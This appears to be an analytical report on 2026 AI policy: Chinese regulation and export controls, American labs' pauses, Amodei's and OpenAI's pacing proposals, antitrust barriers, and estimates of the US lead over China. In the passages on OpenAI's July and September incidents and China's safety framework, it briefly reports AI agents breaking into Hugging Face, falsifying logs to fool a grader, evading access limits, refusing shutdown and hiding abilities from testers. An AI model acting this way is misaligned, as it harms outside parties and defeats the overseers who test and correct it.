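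Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot to invited users a month before, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out in July and adopted many of the suggestions. They no longer required developers to guarantee their training data, only to take effective steps to improve it. They also exempted systems not offered to the public in China, so a lab could keep training a model while it waited for permission to release it.

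A company had to register a public chatbot before releasing it. The regulator adapted a register it had created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on apps such as Douyin. Its inspectors mainly checked whether a model gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials relaxed partly because a chatbot's wrong answer about Taiwan reaches only one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

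Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while officials finished the rules, and released several major products after August 2023, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Baidu waited about five months for approval after its invitation-only launch. This counts as restraint because the companies obeyed the regulator even though their American competitors were not waiting. But the delay held back products more than research, since Chinese developers had built more than a hundred models before the regulator approved any.

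### Why Beijing loosened and then tightened

Singer and Sheehan see the softer rules of July 2023 as part of a cycle in which China's leaders loosen their control of technology companies when they think the country is behind or the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4 per cent and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, so a crackdown on platforms seemed to carry little risk. Growth then fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. ChatGPT had also shown that Chinese developers were behind. The government put off a general AI law, and the state planning agency, whose main concern is growth, signed the 2023 rules directly after the internet regulator and ahead of five other agencies.

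DeepSeek-R1 restored the leaders' confidence in Chinese AI in early 2025 while the economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan call this the first conflict between technological confidence and economic conditions since 2017, and they thought it would make policy harder to predict. But the history they describe suggests that confidence in the technology affects regulation more than growth does. From 2017 to early 2020 the economy grew steadily at about 6.5 per cent a year, yet officials regulated AI lightly because they believed China was still catching up. In 2025 and 2026 officials tightened control despite a weak economy.

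Four periods are too few to prove a rule, and the leaders' confidence does not predict which kind of control they will choose. In 2022 officials worried mainly about what Chinese citizens saw on their phones. By 2026 they were also trying to keep researchers, companies and models from coming under American control.

### Passports, Manus and foreign money

The new limits began with DeepSeek. After the company released R1, officials in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly screened investors before they could meet its leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had information that might count as state secrets. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Even so, competitors were hiring DeepSeek's researchers by the time it raised outside money in 2026.

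Manus, a start-up from Wuhan, makes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In 2025 it moved its registration to Singapore to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. Meta then bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Although the company was registered abroad, its founders were in China, and the authorities temporarily barred them from leaving. Manus then said it would return to "independent operations" and promised to build products for the Chinese market.

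Profit and national advantage conflicted in the case of Manus. Its owners chose to sell, and only the state's order stopped them, so the geopolitical motive was Beijing's, not theirs. The order changed who owned Manus but did not require the company to work more slowly.

Officials have also told Chinese AI companies to ask permission before raising Western money. Some companies that hoped to list in China moved their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to the mainland, presumably to please regulators. In June 2026 the government issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. At about the same time, the commerce ministry began meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s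 top AI models* (2026) attributes the account to three people familiar with the talks. One of them said officials had also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

Anthropic's Mythos model was one reason for the meetings. Two of the sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities feared Washington might use it to attack weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, has argued that China needs its own Mythos. Such fear leads a government to guard its technology, but also gives it a reason to develop that technology faster.

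### The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 in AI. Of these, the draft would ban the export of six and require licences for 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The proposed bans cover tools that write malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, and large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

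The controls could also apply to other large models if they used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or meet the draft's standard for being among the world's leaders. The controls would cover these models' weights (their trained parameters), source code and training methods.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how high the numerical thresholds are. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the parameters that a model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

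6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

V3's training compute was about one-thirtieth of the compute threshold, and its 671 billion parameters are about a third of the parameter threshold. Few developers could reach the compute threshold soon. Training V3 would have taken five months on the roughly 750 advanced chips that a Chinese company can still rent abroad without an American licence, so a run thirty times as large would take more than twelve years. The test of world leadership is vaguer and may matter more.

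The exemptions are wide. A company may sell foreigners access to a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) adds that the draft does not cover AI technology already public through open release or academic papers. The rules would therefore do little to relieve price pressure on American labs, because Chinese labs could keep undercutting them online.

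The export ban does not appear to be law yet, although Hindustan Times describes it that way. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still calling the rules a proposal on 3 December. One part has been in force since 16 October, and it requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license its use there or transfer control of its owner to a foreigner. Less than a week after that date, an account linked to China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. The account had an interest in reassuring investors, but if the report is right, registration has delayed these companies very little.

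The draft may have had more effect on what developers release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship model, so users cannot download and alter the full version.

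The draft was probably not the only reason for these precautions. Researchers had reported in October that hackers were using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, which was embarrassing for Chinese developers generally. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared, Zhipu had already reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. The precautions made the models less useful to attackers without stopping their release.

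### What each measure limits

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | In force | Content, and for some months the pace of release |
| Labels on AI-generated material, 2025 | In force | Content |
| Travel limits on AI staff, 2025 and 2026 | Known from press reports | Export of knowledge |
| Order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 | Manus has returned to independent operation | Ownership |
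| Guidelines for AI agents, May 2026 | Issued | How agents behave in use |
| Rules on overseas deals, June 2026 | Issued | Ownership and export |
| Permission for Western investment, 2026 | Known from press reports | Ownership |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing directly |
| New export catalogue, October 2026 | Draft, with registration in force | Export |
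| Safety standard for AI agents | In preparation | Possibly the pace of release |

Chinese officials take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, at least in official documents and speeches. A 2024 framework drawn up under the internet regulator's guidance warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

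TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that this third edition came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. The framework goes further than any other Chinese official document here in treating speed itself as a danger. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems.

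The same document nevertheless calls AI innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes other countries' export controls, because these could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is non-binding guidance, though regulators can use it as a yardstick. Such guidance may still influence companies in China, as the guidance to Alibaba probably did in 2021. But the Alibaba guidance concerned conduct the regulator had already punished, and no Chinese agency has yet penalised a company for developing AI too quickly.

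The guidelines for agents are more specific. They require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and they give users the final decision. China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the world's first. Such a standard could delay the release of an agent that failed its tests, though the developer could keep training the next one. In November the state planning agency promised to speed up safety standards and build security into development, but it has not announced any limit on the size or speed of training.

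Legal experts suggested stricter rules in May, at a roundtable summarized in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The rules would require a simple filing for basic open models and security reviews for more advanced ones, and would ban public release or use abroad for the most sensitive. This proposal would give officials explicit power to withhold a model from the public. The October draft included only the part about foreign use.

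When American executives called for a slowdown in September, Chinese officials rejected the proposal but not the concern behind it. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day it promised to strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Chinese leaders think they can contain dangerous behaviour without slowing down. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia attributes their resistance to a slowdown to the years China has spent narrowing the gap with American models, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Leia Wang, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, is less sure that containment would work and thinks neither government is ready for a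 real loss-of-control incident.

### Founders who leave

The order against Manus frightened Chinese founders, but many still want to go abroad. Hindustan Times reports that those moving to Singapore have become more discreet. Some start companies with both Chinese and foreign founders. Others give up Chinese grants and arrive with little more than an idea, so that they can build outside China from the start.

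The main attraction of moving abroad is money. The leaders of one Singapore-registered company, which makes software that makes text in images editable, think investors would value it 10 to 15 times higher in the United States than in China. At 10 times the valuation, selling a tenth of the company would raise as much as selling all of it in China.

Tighter controls may drive more people away. Several newcomers said they would not return to China because of reports that it had extended travel limits to AI researchers' relatives. "It's suffocating there," one told the newspaper. China can be sure of stopping such departures only by acting before a founder has built anything, when officials have no reason to notice the founder.

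This evidence is mostly interviews and single cases, and it includes no leading model developer that has left. Leaving would be much harder for a frontier lab than for a small software company. The American chip rule of November 2026 would also make advanced chips hard to get in Singapore. Even the text software company employs most of its engineers as contractors in Chengdu, where Chinese officials can reach them. Departures therefore weaken Beijing's control of ownership more than its ability to stop a large training run in China.

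### The campaign against involution

Beijing has also failed to control competition among the companies that stay. Xi has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the Politburo has begun a formal campaign against involution. The state planning agency told local governments to stop duplicating one another's investments and made it harder to get approval for a data centre. Companies signed self-discipline pledges, officials arranged a few mergers, and a draft amendment to the pricing law would forbid sales below cost. Wang finds no meaningful results from these measures so far. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were still in an intense price war, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen 91 and 85 per cent from their highs that year.

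Local officials have little reason to obey. Suppose that ten cities are each deciding whether to back a robot factory. (The numbers are illustrative.) A factory brings its own city 10 units of benefit in jobs and taxes, but by adding to a glut it costs each of the ten cities 2 units in lower prices and idle plants. A city that builds therefore gains

10 − 2 = 8,

whatever the others do. The country as a whole loses 10 units from every factory, because the total cost is 10 × 2 = 20. If all ten build, each city ends up with 10 − 20 = −10. Every city would be better off if none had built, yet none gains by holding back alone. It is the prisoner's dilemma from the theory of AI races, with mayors in place of labs.

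Local officials have even stronger personal reasons to build. A new factory counts towards the promotion of the official who builds it, and a successor inherits the losses. A mayor who refuses to build can also look disloyal, because Beijing wants every region to adopt AI. Liaoning, a north-eastern province of heavy industry, responded to the AI Plus campaign with a plan for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provinces can evade the instruction to avoid duplication more easily than the call to adopt AI, since any province can argue that its project suits local conditions.

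In the crackdown on platforms, central agencies acted directly against a few named companies, but the campaign against involution relies on local governments to give up projects that benefit them. Beijing also may not mind much if the campaign fails. Wang notes that industry observers doubt the state will act forcefully against overcapacity, because the leaders want AI to spread through the economy, and cheap products and rapid imitation help it do so.

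A limit on the largest training runs would probably be easier to enforce than a limit on duplicate factories. Few companies can carry out such runs, and ministries already deal with them directly, as the commerce ministry did with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in 2026. Local governments would still matter because they can see which data centres are busy, but the officials best placed to report a forbidden run would often be in the city that would lose most if it were stopped.

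## Attempts to slow American AI labs in 2026

Most attempts to slow American AI in 2026 came from the companies building it. Chinese regulators had ordered delays to chatbots in 2023, but American labs had to hold back their own models and hope competitors would not use the time to overtake them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports that by early December eleven weeks of public appeals from the labs had produced no new laws or real enforcement.

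| Attempt | How long it lasted | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Until February | Competing labs |
| Employees' letter, July | Still only a request | The administration |
| OpenAI's pauses in training, August and September | Two weeks in August | Competing labs |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Missed its planned October release | Competing labs, which kept releasing models |
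| White House accord, 29 September | Still voluntary | The administration |
| An agreement between labs on pace | Never reached | Antitrust law |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Competing labs and investors |
| A federal law on pace | Only proposals | The administration and fear of China |

### A dropped pledge and the summer's pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A lab without such a lead is under the most pressure to hurry, so the exception applies when the old promise would have mattered most.

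In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute thought a pause by one lab would only change which lab was in front. Tens of thousands of people had signed a 2023 open letter calling on all labs to stop training for six months, but no lab paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

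An accident at OpenAI in July made the question more urgent. The company was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws, and ran many copies as agents in separate test environments. The agents communicated through a software repository that the environments shared, and together broke into Hugging Face. They also altered records of their activity to trick the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

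By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". It urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A copy of the list saved on 28 July in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. OpenAI's staff had reversed a decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, but the signatories made no such threat. They asked governments to act, which left the outcome to an administration that opposed a slowdown.

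OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another OpenAI agent had got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

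OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. These pauses count as restraint, since OpenAI's managers had the power to stop the work and used it. But a company whose agents have just attacked another business also has legal and commercial reasons to stop, so the pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety alone.

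### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry slow down (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as poorly controlled, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

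Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how this behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk.

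His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

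Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. This was a sensible first step, because Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that pacing is harder to sustain when labs can hide their capabilities until release. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

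The evaluators have had less access than Amodei first promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the labs have done useful things but have not shown evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators' independence is also open to question. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm paid that much might hesitate to report something that would embarrass its client.

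President Trump rejected the slowdown. He called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. He still signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, none of which requires them to slow down. No court can enforce the accord, and a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and the president's displeasure.

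### The November proposals

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The delay will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

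Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay to training, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from building capabilities to safety work, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. Not all of its competitors followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan.

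In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can still influence its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators is consistent with this. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than giving up six weeks of training, and a competitor would get no comparable reward for giving up that time.

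Amodei therefore wants Congress to make the rules binding. His five principles are mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build the next, and power for officials to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, except for safety research.

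A fixed wait matters most when each model speeds up the next. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a lab needs 84 days to build its next model, and that every model halves the time needed for its successor. However many models the lab builds, the total time never reaches

84 + 42 + 21 + … = 168 days.

With a 60-day wait, the second new model would not be ready until day

84 + 60 + 42 = 186.

Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, it would be ready on day 140. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Officials would also have to detect any lab that secretly used its new model.

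Truthout, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model's release or operation only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and a federal court would have to approve the order. Amodei's November principles would also let officials block training.

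OpenAI published a competing proposal hours later. It wants the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety improves. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss L in the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020:

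perplexity = e^L.

A lab that crossed an agreed threshold would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

Perplexity is an incomplete measure of how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between labs and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI measures it on internal code, so outsiders cannot check the results. The proposal also does not specify who would verify the limits or any penalty for exceeding them. Anthropic's plan assigns verification to public agencies, but Congress would first have to give them the necessary powers.

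### Why the labs cannot simply agree to slow down

An agreement between labs might be illegal even if the labs trusted one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

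The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, because the labs have no agreement, but the risk is high if they sign a contract with one another.

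The labs could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers that easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's product. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a lab's lawyers would have to expect years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials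 decline to.

Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption for AI safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, says that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. That may be true of most cooperation. In 2014 the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical warnings about cyberattacks, and labs could probably share evidence of dangerous model behaviour in the same way. But the statement did not cover decisions about output or release dates, which a pause would have to include.

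In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse. An exemption would protect labs that chose to cooperate, but would not bind a lab that refused. It would also let the companies set the terms, which critics fear.

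A law that required every frontier lab to stop at a threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, since the labs would be obeying the law, not conspiring. It would also bind labs that had never agreed to slow down. It would go much further than the 1984 law that made joint research easier, because Congress would have to decide what labs may build and appoint someone to check.

### What the law already requires

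Existing laws mostly require labs to disclose risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Other labs could also comply with such a law without changing how they work.

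The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. Using these powers could delay a release in Europe without stopping training in California. The EU has also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028.

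Congress may act in 2027, after Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models, and would override only weaker state laws. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does.

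Trump can still veto a bill. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump could therefore keep blocking bills for the rest of his term, unless public concern about AI leads enough Republicans to vote to override him.

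### How much of a slowdown the lead over China allows

Amodei accepts that China limits his plan. If American labs slow down by more than their lead and Chinese labs do not slow down, the Chinese labs will pull ahead. The newsletter ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American labs often keep their best models private for longer than Chinese labs do, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the estimate.

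Anthropic's six-week delay is about 1.4 months. Even if Chinese labs lost no speed at all, a delay of that length across the American industry would leave a lead of

7 − 1.4 = 5.6 months.

The race among American labs is much tighter than the race with China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, but only a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Other American labs are therefore the more immediate obstacle to a delay by one company.

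A coordinated slowdown removes that obstacle, but competition from China can still be one. If all American labs worked at half speed for a year while Chinese labs continued as before, the American lead would shrink by six months, to one month. The extra year or two Amodei hoped for would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down.

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown by American AI labs would also slow Chinese labs somewhat, even without an agreement, because Chinese labs learn from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and buy specialised training data once it gets cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind.

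The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. It calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. Adding those 6.5 months to the seven-month lead that Epoch measured gives 13.5 months.

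Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling of the compute ratio R is worth about 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead without distillation ≈ 3.25 × log₂ R months.

If American labs gave up half their compute, R would fall to 8 and this lead to 9.75 months. If distillation still erased 6.5 months of that lead, the Americans would stay 3.25 months ahead. If it erased half, as in IFP's estimate, they would stay about 4.9 months ahead. They would keep a lead in both cases despite such a large cut in compute, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

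The formula depends on compute buying the same amount of progress in both countries. DeepSeek's V3 performed about as well as Meta's largest Llama model on roughly an eleventh of the chip hours. On IFP's scale, an elevenfold saving is worth

3.25 × log₂ 11 ≈ 11 months.

Meta was not the most efficient American lab, and DeepSeek could use research that Meta's engineers had not yet seen, so this example exaggerates the Chinese advantage. ChinaTalk also replies that labs with more compute can run more experiments and should find more efficient methods themselves. Still, a single large efficiency gain could cancel most of the advantage that IFP attributes to compute.

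The estimate for distillation is less certain because there is little evidence for it, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. It may also be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences hide a model's reasoning better than its actions. A developer who uses Claude to write software needs to see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and Chinese labs can train on those records. Coding is also the skill that matters most when models help build their successors.

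If American labs stopped, the time China needed to catch up could differ from the American lead of 13 to 14 months. Chinese labs could keep learning from models already on sale and methods already published, and the lack of new American work would affect them only once they had used these up. American labs could make that happen sooner by stopping before they released their newest models.

American labs might lose less of their lead if they held back releases while continuing development. If they kept each model private for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. Anthropic's pause on new releases is a small example. But holding back releases would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American labs, and models used only internally could still help build successors or attack other companies, as OpenAI's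 did.

### Who would gain, and how large a lead is enough

Trump objects that any slowdown risks handing the future to China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks nothing else would matter if China led. Estimates of the American lead do not support this objection to a six-week delay, which would use up only a fraction of that lead. The objection is much stronger against a slowdown of a year or more that China does not match, and ChinaTalk's reply to it depends on uncertain estimates of how much China copies.

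The New Indian Express examines the same problem using a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. In the model, the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Both sides may pause, or both may race. They may also both prefer to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

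Amodei expects China to sprint, so he wants tighter chip controls to keep it from catching up. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting only when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. That is a reason to share evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing, in addition to withholding chips. China's safety framework already warns about such incidents.

Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted a deal. Amodei compares a limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators might solve this problem in American labs, but China would have to let foreign evaluators into its own labs.

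Chinese commentators suspect that the Americans want to keep their lead. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei gives them some grounds for suspicion, since he asks China to cooperate while wanting to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible.

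American critics suspect that the labs' calls for a slowdown serve their own commercial interests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford fixed compliance costs that small developers cannot. His objection would be weaker if the law applied only to frontier labs, since makers of small custom models would escape the cost, though a start-up trying to reach the frontier would not. Even if Anthropic benefited from such a law, it could still be right about the danger.

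Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, doubts that any lead will be large enough to satisfy Washington. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how far ahead the United States had to be. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, yet the belief that China is catching up persists. Qian attributes this belief partly to people mistaking other Chinese strengths, such as electricity, data and talent, for a lead in advanced models.

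Electricity is of limited use to a lab without advanced chips, and Chinese and American labs train largely on the same internet text. The flow of talent still favours the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Officials could reasonably argue that a seven-month lead matters more as AI becomes more powerful, so the lead they need may keep growing. But unless they say in advance how long a lead would be enough, they can use this argument to postpone a slowdown indefinitely.
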